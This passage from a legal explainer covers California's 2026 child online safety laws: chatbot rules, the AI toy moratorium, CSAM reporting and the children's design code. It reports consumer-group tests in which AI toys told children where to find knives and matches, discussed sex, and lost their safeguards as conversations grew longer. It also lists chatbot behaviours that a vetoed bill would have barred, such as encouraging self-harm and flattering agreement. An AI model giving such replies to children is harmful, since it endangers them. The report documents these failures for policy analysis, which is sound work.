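Business groups objected most to the standard of emotional harm, because children vary so much in age and temperament. A phrase that a 17-year-old would laugh at might terrify an eight-year-old, and the law doesn't specify how old the "reasonable child" is.

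The signed law requires the assessment for new releases and substantial changes. Earlier versions made it annual, and GovBuddy's summary describes it that way. A chatbot already available on 1 July 2027 needs no assessment until its operator substantially modifies it, but major companies replace or update their models often, so most will need one soon. The assessments stay private, but the public will see a child safety policy in which the operator describes its precautions in general terms.

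Independent audits check whether an operator follows the law. The first is due by 1 January 2029, or before public release if the chatbot is first released after that date. Operators must then have another audit every two years, or sooner if a planned modification increases the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032, so many small companion apps will have no audit for five years after the law takes effect.

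The operator must send a summary of the audit to the Attorney General within 30 business days and publish a more general one within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause" and must keep it confidential, but may use it to enforce the law.

SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill about registering AI auditors. Newsom signed AB 1405 too, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that it became law on 9 September. If it takes effect by 1 January 2027, as expected, the shorter version applies. That version omits several rules on auditors' independence and competence, presumably because AB 1405 also deals with auditors. It also omits the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, though the official digest at the start of SB 1119 still mentions it.

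### Penalties and lawsuits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of SB 1119 and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently failed to apply the time limits for 1,000 children, and a court counted one violation per child, the maximum penalty would be $5 million. A social media company that negligently gave 1,000 children an addictive feed could owe $25 million under AB 1709. Chatbot penalties could still grow large because each further violation can add to the total. The business coalition had complained that every missed reminder could count as a separate violation.

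A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Families can sue over the crisis protocol, default settings, AI notices, safeguards such as usage reminders, or barred conduct, including prohibited advertising during a chat. Under SB 1119, only prosecutors can enforce the limits on selling and sharing children's data, the risk assessments, the audits and the three-year records. A successful plaintiff receives actual damages and attorney's fees, and can ask the court to order changes.

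The June version of SB 1119 expressly allowed punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, but the signed text does not. It also lacks SB 243's minimum of $1,000 per violation. A child whose chatbot simulated romance with her has a new legal protection, but she can therefore recover money under SB 1119 only if she proves that she was harmed.

The law is named after Adam Raine, but its clause on lawsuits doesn't mention parents whose child has died. Those parents would probably rely on California's general rules on wrongful death and on claims that continue after a victim's death. SB 1119 preserves other legal claims, so the suits against OpenAI can continue under ordinary negligence and product liability law.

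### A gap between January and July 2027

The duties start on several dates:

| Date | What begins or ends |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Age determination or protections for all; repeal of SB 243's three duties toward known minors; the toy moratorium |
| 1 July 2027 | Time limits and other defaults, barred conduct, advertising rules, crisis protocol, parent alerts, record-keeping and risk assessments; SB 243's annual reports |
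| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the first test of safety features with families and for the Attorney General to open a public complaint system |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of large operators' existing chatbots |
| 1 January 2031 | End of the toy moratorium |
| 1 January 2032 | End of the audit exemption for smaller operators |

SB 1119 repeals SB 243's rules on known minors six months before its own protections begin on 1 July 2027, because it doesn't delay the repeal. In the first half of 2027, neither law will specifically require break reminders or measures against sexually explicit material for children. The option to give all users the children's protections will also have no effect until July.

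The gap may be a side effect of trying to simplify the rules. TechNet had complained that SB 243 and SB 1119 set different standards for the same reminders and sexual content, and the repeal removes that overlap.

Large companies are unlikely to remove protections they will need again in July, and they would risk negligence claims if they did. But families would still lose the right to sue under SB 243 for violations of those three duties during the gap. SB 300, which would have amended the same section of SB 243, can't close that gap because the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026).

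### The four-year moratorium on AI toys

SB 867 bans making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possessing one with the intent to sell it, or offering one to a retailer. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2031.

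The law forbids possessing a chatbot toy only with intent to sell or exchange it, so a family may keep one it already owns. GovBuddy's summary mentions a ban on "possession" without this limit. Shops cannot sell leftover stock after the ban begins, because the law has no exception for toys made earlier. The word "person" could also cover a parent who sells a used toy online.

The age limit changed repeatedly. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots* describes the January 2026 version as covering toys for children 12 or younger. The version the Senate passed in May covered toys for anyone under 18, according to the Canadian Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026), and the Assembly's amendments lowered the limit to under 16.

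SB 867 uses the same definition of a companion chatbot as SB 1119, with the same three exclusions. A doll that plays recorded phrases is still legal. So is a chatbot app on a phone, because an app is not a physical product. Three kinds of product are harder to classify:

- A robot that chats freely but erases everything after each session may not be able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A company might remove a toy's memory in order to keep selling it.
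- A plush animal may be silent itself while an app on the parent's phone speaks for it. It is unclear whether the toy then "includes" the chatbot.
- A desktop robot sold to adults may appeal to ten-year-olds. The seller's label would not settle the matter, because the definition also covers products *designed* for children's play.

SB 1119 may cover toys that families already own. If a company still runs a toy's chatbot for a Californian child in July 2027, it must apply the time limits and other protections. Most toys have no operating system that sends an age signal, so the company would have to establish age another way or treat every user as a child.

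SB 867 sets no penalties of its own, but it is in the same chapter of law as SB 243, so an injured person can seek a court order, actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and attorney's fees. The Senate Committee on Appropriations expected such suits to increase court costs (*SB 867*, 2026). Public prosecutors could probably also sue under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

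### The toys that discussed matches, knives and sex

The best-known tests came from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, which published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* in November 2025. Its researchers held long conversations with AI toys, including Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Miko 3, a small robot; and Grok, a rocket-shaped plush toy from Curio, unrelated to the chatbot of the same name.

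Kumma performed worst. It told the researchers where to find knives and matches, and it discussed sexual practices in detail after they raised the subject. Miko 3 told a user whose age was set at five where to find matches and plastic bags. Curio's toy more often refused or referred the user to an adult. The toys' safeguards tended to weaken as conversations grew longer.

FoloToy suspended sales and announced a safety review. OpenAI, whose model the Kumma bear had used, cut off the company's access. FoloToy put the bear back on sale later that month. Senator Padilla then proposed SB 867. His statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill cites toys that gave explicit sexual advice and tips on finding knives and matches.

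The tests show that products on sale for young children could produce dangerous replies, but not how often this happens in ordinary play, because adult testers chose the subjects and kept pressing. The results also differed greatly between toys, which matters in deciding whether to ban them all or set a safety standard that the better ones could meet.

### The case against the ban

After the tests, the Toy Association, the main US trade group, pointed out that toys from responsible companies already have to meet more than 100 federal safety standards and federal rules on children's online privacy. But the safety standards cover physical hazards such as choking and lead, and the privacy rules cover data, so neither limits what a toy may tell a young child about things like matches.

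A stronger argument against the ban is that it treats careful and careless manufacturers alike. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, supports protecting minors but calls SB 867 too broad. Its *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) warns that the ban would deny children potentially useful technology and discourage innovation and investment. For instance, a well-designed toy might help a child practice a language without a screen. From July 2027, SB 1119 will also require reasonable measures against much of the conduct the tests exposed, so opponents can ask why toys need a separate ban.

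Supporters can answer that SB 1119 suits teenagers better than toddlers. A four-year-old can't read a notice that her bear is an AI and may not understand one that she hears, and she is more likely than a 15-year-old to believe that it has feelings. Parents also tend to supervise a stuffed animal less closely than a phone. For young children, a temporary ban does little harm compared with a toy that gives dangerous advice. The argument is weaker for a 15-year-old, who can't buy a talking robot but can use a chatbot with the same abilities on her phone for two hours a day.

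In *Author of Nation’s First Chatbot Protections Proposes First-In-The-Nation Moratorium on AI Chatbots*, Padilla's office described the moratorium as time to develop safety regulations, but the signed law doesn't direct any agency to write them. Unless the legislature acts before 2031, AI toys will return to California shops without safety standards written for them, subject mainly to the general rules for companion chatbots.

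## Reporting and removing child sexual abuse material

Two of the laws Newsom signed on 10 September deal with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and press reports described both without giving their bill numbers. AB 1946, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, gives social media platforms 48 hours to block material that a user reports. CalMatters summarized it as expanding companies' responsibilities over child abuse content. The other law, on altered and AI-generated images, is almost certainly SB 1276, by Senator Susan Rubio, which changes a criminal offense and the reporting duties of teachers, doctors and other professionals. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

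### Federal reporting and AB 1394

Federal law requires US online services to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a federally chartered nonprofit, once they become aware of it. NCMEC's CyberTipline passes the reports to police. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended the duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. Companies do not have to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for any of this, though many do so voluntarily (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1946 (Wicks)*, 2026).

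That system informs the police, but it does not give the child in the picture a way to have it removed. California's AB 1394, passed in 2023 and in force since January 2025, required platforms to provide one. The original text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3273.66*, allowed only an identifiable minor shown in the material to use it. The platform normally had 30 days to block the material. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* allows up to 60 days when the delay is beyond the company's control.

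Congress then passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025. It requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including realistic AI forgeries, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or a representative. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act. NCMEC runs a separate removal service, also called Take It Down, that is voluntary for platforms.

### How image matching works

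A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from an image. The same file always produces the same hash, so a platform can compare each upload with a list of hashes of known abuse images without anyone looking at the picture. Because altering one pixel completely changes a simple hash, platforms often use "perceptual" hashes, which stay similar when someone crops or resizes an image slightly.

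NCMEC analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, that list had 12.1 million hashes and 78 companies were using it, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

Hash matching finds only images that are already on a list, so it misses new photographs and newly generated AI images. A person, or software that estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse, has to identify those first. The Take It Down service can shorten the process, because the person depicted can submit a hash of the image herself. Participating platforms can then catch later copies, but if the offender generates a new version, it will have a different hash.

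### What AB 1946 changes

| | AB 1394 | AB 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | An identifiable minor shown in the material | Any user who lives in California |
| Material covered | Child pornography as federal law defines it, and obscene material showing a minor | The federal definition, plus intimate images of an identifiable minor, including realistic digital forgeries |
| Review by a person | Not required | Required if there is no hash match and the platform hasn't blocked the material |
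| Deadline for blocking | 30 days | 48 hours |
| Notices to the reporting user | Receipt within 36 hours, then updates | Action taken within 72 hours, final answer within seven days |
| Limit when delay is beyond the company's control | 60 days | 10 days |
| Other copies on the platform | Reasonable efforts to block them | Same |
| Who can sue | The reporting user | The person depicted, whoever made the report, and public prosecutors |

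The signed text of the law does not require platforms to run every report through hash matching, only to tell the reporting user whether they have done so. GovBuddy's *AB 1946* (2026) includes this text, but the summary above it says platforms will run every report through hash matching. Earlier versions of the bill did require this, as the digests collected in CalMatters' *AB 1946* (2026) show.

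The new definition of CSAM covers nudity as well as sexual conduct. That makes it easier to remove images made by "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nudes. But the definition has no exception for innocent pictures. Read literally, it includes a parent's photograph of a toddler in the bath, or the famous news photograph of a naked nine-year-old fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Since any Californian user can now report such a picture and the penalties for leaving up real CSAM are high, platforms will probably remove some lawful images.

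### One report, from the form to the final answer

AB 1946 applies only to social media platforms. If a classmate uses an app to turn a 15-year-old girl's photograph into a realistic nude and posts it on a social media platform, the law applies to the platform but not to the app that made the image.

The girl must first find the reporting form. AB 1946 requires the form to be "clear and conspicuous" and free of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate or obstruct users. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2026), the bill's sponsor, wrote that 99% of people who tried to report sexual exploitation to Meta never got through. But it quotes broader testimony, that only 1% of people who had bad experiences on Instagram finished a report. That figure suggests the process discouraged reporting, but it isn't the failure rate for CSAM reports.

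Her report must contain enough information for the platform to find the image, such as the name of the account that posted it, but the platform can't require any particular detail. If she has only a screenshot of a post that has since disappeared, the platform may answer that it doesn't host the image. She or a friend must also be a user of the platform, because the law doesn't give non-users access to the form.

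The image is new, so hash matching finds nothing. A person must then review it, unless the platform blocks it. The reviewer must decide whether there is a reasonable basis to believe it is CSAM, which can be difficult if the girl looks older than 18 or the forgery is crude. The law doesn't specify how the girl should prove her age, and it gives her no right to appeal to the platform if the reviewer decides against her.

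If the report succeeds, the platform must block the image within 48 hours. In 2025, images and videos stayed up for an average of 2.6 days after NCMEC asked companies to remove them, so some companies will have to work faster. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find other copies, but only on its own service, so the girl needs to report the image separately to every other platform where it appears, or use Take It Down to reach several at once.

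The form must accept reports about images in unencrypted direct messages, but AB 1946 defines "block" as removing material from public view. So it is unclear whether the platform must also remove a copy from a recipient's inbox.

### Penalties, lawsuits and audits

Public prosecutors, who had no role under AB 1394, can seek up to $250,000 for each day that a platform lacks a working form or fails to block material on time. A platform that blocked an image ten days late could owe up to $2.5 million. The text is unclear on whether two overlooked reports would double that amount. A company is not liable if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that the cause of the violation was beyond its control, such as a failure at an outside hosting company that it could not have guarded against.

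Late notices carry a penalty of up to $75,000 for a first violation and up to $250,000 a day for later or prolonged ones. These penalties don't apply when the report comes from the person depicted or someone acting for them, so the person depicted has to rely on their own right to sue.

She can recover her actual damages, attorney's fees and statutory damages of up to $250,000 per violation. Unlike a plaintiff using AB 2, she doesn't have to prove negligence. The maximum for statutory damages falls to $125,000 if the platform blocked the image before she sued. For most violations, it falls to $75,000 if the platform takes part in Take It Down, acts on new hashes within 36 hours and meets several other conditions. One of those conditions still uses AB 1394's 30-day deadline for a final answer, so a platform that answers after 20 days breaks the new seven-day rule but can still qualify for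 the $75,000 maximum.

AB 1946 also tightens a separate rule against knowingly facilitating the commercial sexual exploitation of minors, such as trafficking. A platform that breaks that rule owes $1 million to $4 million for each act. Previously, the law presumed that a platform knew about exploitation only if users had reported the material for four consecutive months. From 2027, a single report of actual CSAM is enough. The victim must still show that the platform's design was a substantial factor in the exploitation.

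Companies were already required to remove images within 30 days. The California District Attorneys Association confused this deadline with another rule when it argued, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the old rule let companies leave images up for four months before acting.

A platform can avoid this liability by auditing its design twice a year, acting within 30 days on the risks it finds, and giving the audits to its board. It must now also send the audits to the Attorney General, who must keep them confidential.

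### SB 1276 and AI-generated images

SB 1276 adds AI-generated CSAM to what mandated reporters, the nearly 50 categories of professionals who must report suspected child abuse, are required to report. This material was already illegal in California. The legislature added "digitally altered or artificial-intelligence-generated matter" to the crime of sexual exploitation of a child in 2024, as the Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1276* (2026) explains, but a separate definition applies to mandated reporters. From 2027, a teacher who learns that students are sharing an AI-generated image of a classmate in a sexual act must report it to the police or county welfare authorities. Failure to report is a misdemeanor.

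The bill also widens the crime, which previously covered people who knowingly developed, duplicated, printed or exchanged such images. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 1276* (2026), it will now also cover people who knowingly download, stream or access them. This matters most for livestreamed abuse, which may leave no file. A first offense carries up to a year in jail and a $2,000 fine. Children who only viewed the material are exempt, but those who made or forwarded it are not.

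### What the national counts measure

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. About 1.5 million reports had some connection with generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024. Most of that increase came from one company. Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million reports of suspected CSAM in data for training AI models, and none included information that police could use to find an offender or a victim. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides up the rest:

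| AI-related reports in 2025, excluding Amazon's | Number |
|---|---|
| Users altering or otherwise using AI on a CSAM file, without text prompts | 145,000+ |
| Users uploading a file and trying to generate CSAM with text prompts | 30,000+ |
| Other companies finding CSAM in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
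| Not enough information to tell | 133,000+ |

Even without Amazon's reports, the total was about five times the 2024 figure. AI-generated images may be more common than companies recognize. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted them had marked only about 11,000 that way.

The counts measure what companies noticed and reported, not how many children suffered abuse. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos in the 2025 reports were unique, and pictures of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Five companies submitted over three-quarters of the reports. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, largely because the law now requires companies to make them. Only 9% of all reports concerned activity in the United States, so the total provides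 little information about California.

### Why the state can't simply order companies to search

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. When a company scans its users' files for its own reasons, prosecutors can normally use what it finds. But if a state orders the scan, a defendant can argue that the company acted as a government agent and needed a warrant. If the court agreed, it could exclude the images from the trial, and the offender might go free.

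Even when a company scans voluntarily, police may need a warrant to view the files it reports. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a man's email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. An investigator then viewed them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was an unlawful search because it went beyond Google's own search.

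Industry groups raised the issue while AB 1946 still required hash matching for every report. The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that the mandate could cause problems and encouraged Wicks to keep working on it. The final law drops mandatory matching but keeps the human review, which a defendant could still argue is a search ordered by the state. That argument would be weaker than one against general scanning, because the platform examines only what a user has reported, that user has usually seen the image already, and the platform can avoid the review by blocking the image.

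### Images of children who do not exist

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban child pornography because its production harms children. Twenty years later, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, it struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors. The Court reasoned that wholly virtual images record no crime and that making them creates no victims.

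According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1276 (Rubio)* (2026), California Attorneys for Criminal Justice, a group of defense lawyers, argued that the bill has the same flaw because it does not require the abuse of a real child. The group also cited *People v. Gerber* (2011), in which a California court held that pasting a girl's face onto pictures of naked adults was not enough for a child pornography conviction.

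The objection is strongest when an image shows an invented child and isn't legally obscene. Obscene images have no First Amendment protection, whether or not the child exists. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether the First Amendment protects altered pictures of recognizable children, but noted that such pictures harm real people. A federal appeals court upheld a conviction for such pictures in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011). SB 1276 probably avoids most of the problem because, as the defense lawyers themselves accepted, its wording requires the depiction of an actual person.

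The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also replied that image generators victimize real people because they are trained on pictures of them. It is uncertain whether that argument would satisfy *Ashcroft*, since the harm is much less direct than in *Ferber*.

An earlier version of AB 1946 covered anyone who "reasonably appears to be" a minor, which could have included lawful images of young-looking adults. Wicks narrowed the bill, and the signed text requires the identifiable person in an intimate image to be a minor.

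### Encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption allows only the sender and recipient to read a message, not the company that carries it. AB 1946 exempts encrypted messaging services and the encrypted parts of larger platforms. Offenders can therefore use the exempt channels, and a company could avoid some of its duties by encrypting more of its service.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1946 (Wicks)* (2026), CyberTipline reports fell by 19% in 2024, adjusted for Meta's new practice of combining related reports. The committee attributes almost all of the decline to Meta's adoption of encryption. Meta could no longer see many of the messages, so the drop in reports does not necessarily mean that abuse declined.

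Defenders of encryption reply that it protects everyone's messages, including those of children and abuse victims, from criminals and hostile governments. A company can't scan encrypted messages on its servers, so a duty to search them would force it to weaken the encryption or inspect files on users' devices. Apple proposed a version of on-device matching in 2021 but abandoned it after critics warned that governments could use it to look for other material.

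Encryption also doesn't prevent every report, because the recipient of an encrypted image can see it and send it to the company. WhatsApp, which encrypts messages by default, made more than 500,000 CyberTipline reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. California could have required encrypted services to accept reports from recipients without requiring them to scan anything, but AB 1946 lets the companies decide whether to do so.

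## Children's data, default settings and the remaining bills

AB 2246, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, repeals California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 and replaces it with a version drafted to withstand court challenges. It covers games, shops and streaming services as well as social media and chatbots, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It became law on 10 September as Chapter 187 of the 2026 statutes (CalMatters, 2026), three chapters after AB 1856, which supports counting it among the 13.

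### What the 2022 code required

The legislature based the 2022 code on a British one. Instead of applying only when a company knew that a user was a child, it required a service to be safe for children from the start if they were likely to use it, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), a staff analysis of the April version. Its main rules were:

- Before launching a new service or feature, a company had to write a data protection impact assessment, which described how the product could harm children, and a plan to reduce the risks. The Attorney General could demand a copy.
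- It had to estimate users' ages or give everyone the children's protections.
- It had to set children's privacy settings to a high level by default.
- It could not use a child's data in a way it had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being.
- It could not profile children by default, collect data it did not need or reuse data for a new purpose. Each rule had an exception for a "compelling reason" that the practice was in children's best interests.
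- It could not use dark patterns to make children give up data or privacy, or do anything else materially detrimental to them.

### The rulings against the code

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued in December 2022. Courts have since ruled four times, each time on a preliminary injunction.

1. **September 2023.** Judge Beth Labson Freeman, of the federal trial court in San Jose, blocked the whole code. She held that limits on collecting and using information restrict speech, and that the state had not shown that the rules would reduce harm to children. She also thought that estimating ages could make companies collect more data about children.
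2. **August 2024.** The Ninth Circuit kept the block on the impact assessments. They forced companies to give opinions on whether content might harm children and then to act on those opinions, which the court saw as making private companies censor for the state. It lifted the rest of the injunction because Freeman had not compared the code's lawful and unlawful uses, as *Moody v. NetChoice* requires when someone challenges a law as a whole.
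3. **March 2025.** Freeman blocked the whole code again. She reasoned that a company can tell whether children are likely to use its service only by looking at the service's content, so the code had to pass strict scrutiny, and it failed.
4. **March 2026.** The Ninth Circuit lifted the block on the coverage definition and the age-estimation rule. It kept the block on the rules about data use and dark patterns because their wording was too vague, and the impact assessments stayed blocked too. According to Ungovr, it sent the case back for Freeman to decide whether the remaining rules could stand without the blocked ones.

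The last ruling lifted a preliminary injunction against the code's age requirements because NetChoice had not yet shown it was likely to win on that point. The ruling did not finally decide whether the requirements are lawful. They also never required age verification, since a company could estimate ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored AB 2246, therefore overstated the ruling when it said the court "upheld the age verification requirements".

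### How AB 2246 changes the blocked rules

Wicks introduced AB 2246 in February 2026 as a placeholder that made trivial changes to cannabis law. It became a children's design bill on 6 April, weeks after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Until August, it would have added a second code alongside the first. Senate amendments on 21 August changed the bill so that it would replace the first code, and LegiScan's *CA AB2246* (2026) records that the Senate then passed it 39–0.

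| Rule in the 2022 code | In AB 2246 | Does the change answer the courts? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Dropped | Yes |
| No "materially detrimental" use of data | Dropped, and replaced with a duty to take reasonable steps against four kinds of harm | Partly |
| No profiling by default | Kept, with a narrower exception | Mostly |
| No unneeded collection or reuse of data | Kept, without the "best interests" exception | Mostly |
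| No dark patterns | Narrowed to designs that affect data and privacy | Mostly |
| Coverage definition and age estimation (no longer blocked) | Kept, with age estimation now tied to device signals | The Ninth Circuit had already lifted the block |

Courts objected that the "best interests" exception was too vague to tell companies what they could do. The legislature responded by deleting it from the rules on profiling and data collection, which are now stricter because companies can no longer rely on it. AB 2246 also removes the exception from the rule on default settings.

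The new duty to take reasonable steps is the part most open to another challenge. It covers the same four harms that SB 1119 requires chatbot operators to test for, including "severe and reasonably foreseeable" psychological harm to "a reasonable child". That wording is more precise than "materially detrimental", but, as in SB 1119, the text doesn't specify the child's age.

AB 2246 deals better with the complaint about censorship. It requires no written opinion about content, and it cannot be read to make a company monitor or remove other people's posts, restrict lawful speech or rank content in a particular way. If a court strikes down one of its rules, the others remain in force where they can work without it.

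### Which services the law covers

AB 2246 protects Californians under 18 and applies to any online service, product or feature "likely to be accessed by children". One of these indicators can be enough to show that:

- The service is directed to children under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which protects those under 13.
- Reliable evidence shows that a significant number of children routinely use it.
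- It carries advertisements marketed to children.
- It is substantially similar to a service that a significant number of children routinely use.
- It has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, or celebrities who appeal to them.
- The company's own research shows that children make up a significant part of its audience.

The law does not define "significant". Under the rule on similar services, a new rival to a popular children's game could be covered before it has any players.

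AB 2246 takes its definition of a business from California's general privacy law. That definition covers for-profit companies with annual revenue above roughly $27 million, and smaller ones that either trade in the data of at least 100,000 people or households or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. AB 2246 therefore does not apply to public schools, most nonprofits and many small apps. It also exempts internet providers, phone companies, and the delivery or use of physical products.

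### Rules on data, location and design

AB 2246 prohibits companies from collecting children's data that they don't need to provide their service, and it makes no exception for consent. Companies may still require the data they do need. CalMatters described the bill as preventing businesses from collecting children's data as a condition of using their services, but the signed text has no such rule.

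A company may reuse a child's data only for certain purposes, such as security, auditing and "system improvement". The last term is broad enough that a company could argue it includes training an AI model on children's schoolwork, though the company would still have to show that it needed the data to do so.

Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests, health or behavior. A company may profile a child by default only if it has appropriate safeguards and the profiling is necessary either to provide the service the child is knowingly using or to improve a child's safety, privacy or education.

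A company may not collect, sell or share a child's precise location by default unless the service the child requested strictly requires it, and then only for as long as necessary. The company must show the child an obvious sign while it is collecting the location, and must also signal to the child whenever a parent or anyone else is using the service to monitor or track them.

The ban on dark patterns has a drafting flaw. It forbids using them to lead children to provide more personal information than the service would reasonably need "to forego privacy protections", and an "or" seems to be missing before the quoted phrase. The sensible reading is that the law forbids leading children either to provide extra data or to give up privacy protections, but a defendant could argue that a prosecutor must prove both.

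Default settings must offer "a high level of privacy", which the law doesn't define. The Attorney General may write regulations to clarify this and other requirements.

### A homework app that asks for too much

Suppose a company with $40 million in annual revenue runs a homework app. When a 14-year-old boy first opens the app, the company asks for his birth date, contacts and location.

**Birth date.** The app should already have an age signal from his phone showing that he is between 13 and 15. If the company wants his birth date to choose suitable exercises, it will have difficulty showing that his school grade isn't enough. If no signal arrives, the company may ask for the date to estimate his age, but must then delete it. The April version of the bill banned companies from using age-check data for any other purpose. The signed text instead bans them from keeping it for any other purpose,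 but the general limit on reuse still prohibits most of the uses that the April wording would have banned.

**Contacts.** An algebra app can explain algebra without a child's address book, so the company is not allowed to upload it, even if the child taps "allow". If the child starts a study group and picks a classmate to invite, the app can use that one contact. A screen with the message that all the child's friends have shared their contacts, and with the "skip" button hidden, would probably be a dark pattern.

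**Location.** The app doesn't need his precise location to help with homework. If he asks it to find the nearest open library, it may use his location for that search while showing him that it is doing so.

A learning app may record which problems a child gets wrong and use that record to choose the next ones. This is profiling, but it is necessary for the service the child is using. The company may not use the same record to advertise private tutoring.

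AB 2246 also lets a child cancel any contract term that he or a parent agreed to "as a result of a design feature" of the service. If a false countdown timer led the boy's mother to buy a year's subscription, he could cancel the renewal term. California already lets minors cancel most contracts they make themselves, so the main change is that they can now cancel terms a parent agreed to. The right may be hard to use, because the law doesn't define "design feature" and doesn't let families sue under it. The boy could refuse to pay, but he might need to rely on another law to get a refund.

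### Penalties

The signed text keeps the penalties from the earlier versions, up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Those are double the maximums in the 2022 code. If the homework company took the contacts of 10,000 Californian children, the maximum for a single violation affecting all of them would be:

- negligent violation: 10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million
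- intentional violation: 10,000 × $15,000 = $150 million

Unlike AB 1709, the law doesn't list factors that a court must consider when setting the amount. It also drops the 90-day period for correcting violations, which the 2022 code gave to companies that had substantially complied with the rules on impact assessments.

The 2022 code left enforcement to the Attorney General alone, and AB 2246 adds other public prosecutors. The legislature's fiscal staff estimated that enforcing the April version of the bill would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if the Attorney General hired people to do it. That would pay for only a few lawyers, so help from local prosecutors could matter.

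### The bills on schools and digital wellness

News reports and legislative records identify eight of the 13 bills by number. For the other five, Xinhua, citing the governor's office, lists three subjects: school-issued devices, student data and digital wellness. It doesn't say what these bills require or who must comply. Under California's usual rule for new laws, these five take effect on 1 January 2027.

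**School-issued devices.** Schools that receive federal discounts on internet access must already filter obscene images and monitor what students do online. California's Phone-Free School Act of 2024 gave school districts until July 2026 to adopt a policy limiting smartphone use, but it does not cover the laptops and tablets schools issue. A law on those devices could place duties on districts, their suppliers or both.

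**Student data.** Since 2016, California has barred companies that run websites and apps for schools from selling students' information, using it for targeted advertising or building profiles for anything but school purposes. The law has no revenue threshold, so it already covers small companies that AB 2246 leaves out, but only if they designed and marketed their product for schools. It may not cover a homework app sold directly to families.

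**Digital wellness** usually means healthy habits in using technology, such as managing screen time, rather than rules for how products work. In 2023 California told the commission that advises on its school curriculum to consider adding media literacy, including how to judge whether online information is reliable. The new bill could extend that teaching, but its subject alone doesn't show whether it creates a duty for schools, a state agency or companies.

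## Who supported and opposed the bills

In October 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on companion chatbots by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. He supported its aim but feared that it would keep minors off chatbots altogether, and he promised to develop another bill in 2026. SB 1119 covers much of the same conduct but requires operators to take reasonable precautions against it, whereas AB 1064 would have required chatbots that could not foreseeably engage in it. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, supported SB 1119.

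OpenAI's support can explain only part of the package, because Newsom also signed AB 1709 and AB 2 over the technology industry's objections.

### The veto of AB 1064

AB 1064 would have prohibited operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it was foreseeably capable of any of six kinds of behavior. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists them:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
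- offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit exchanges
- putting agreement with the child ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- pursuing engagement at the expense of the other safeguards

Common Sense Media was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. Supporters included California's pediatricians, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. Supporters argued that companies had deliberately designed chatbots to simulate intimacy, and that children are poorly equipped to resist it.

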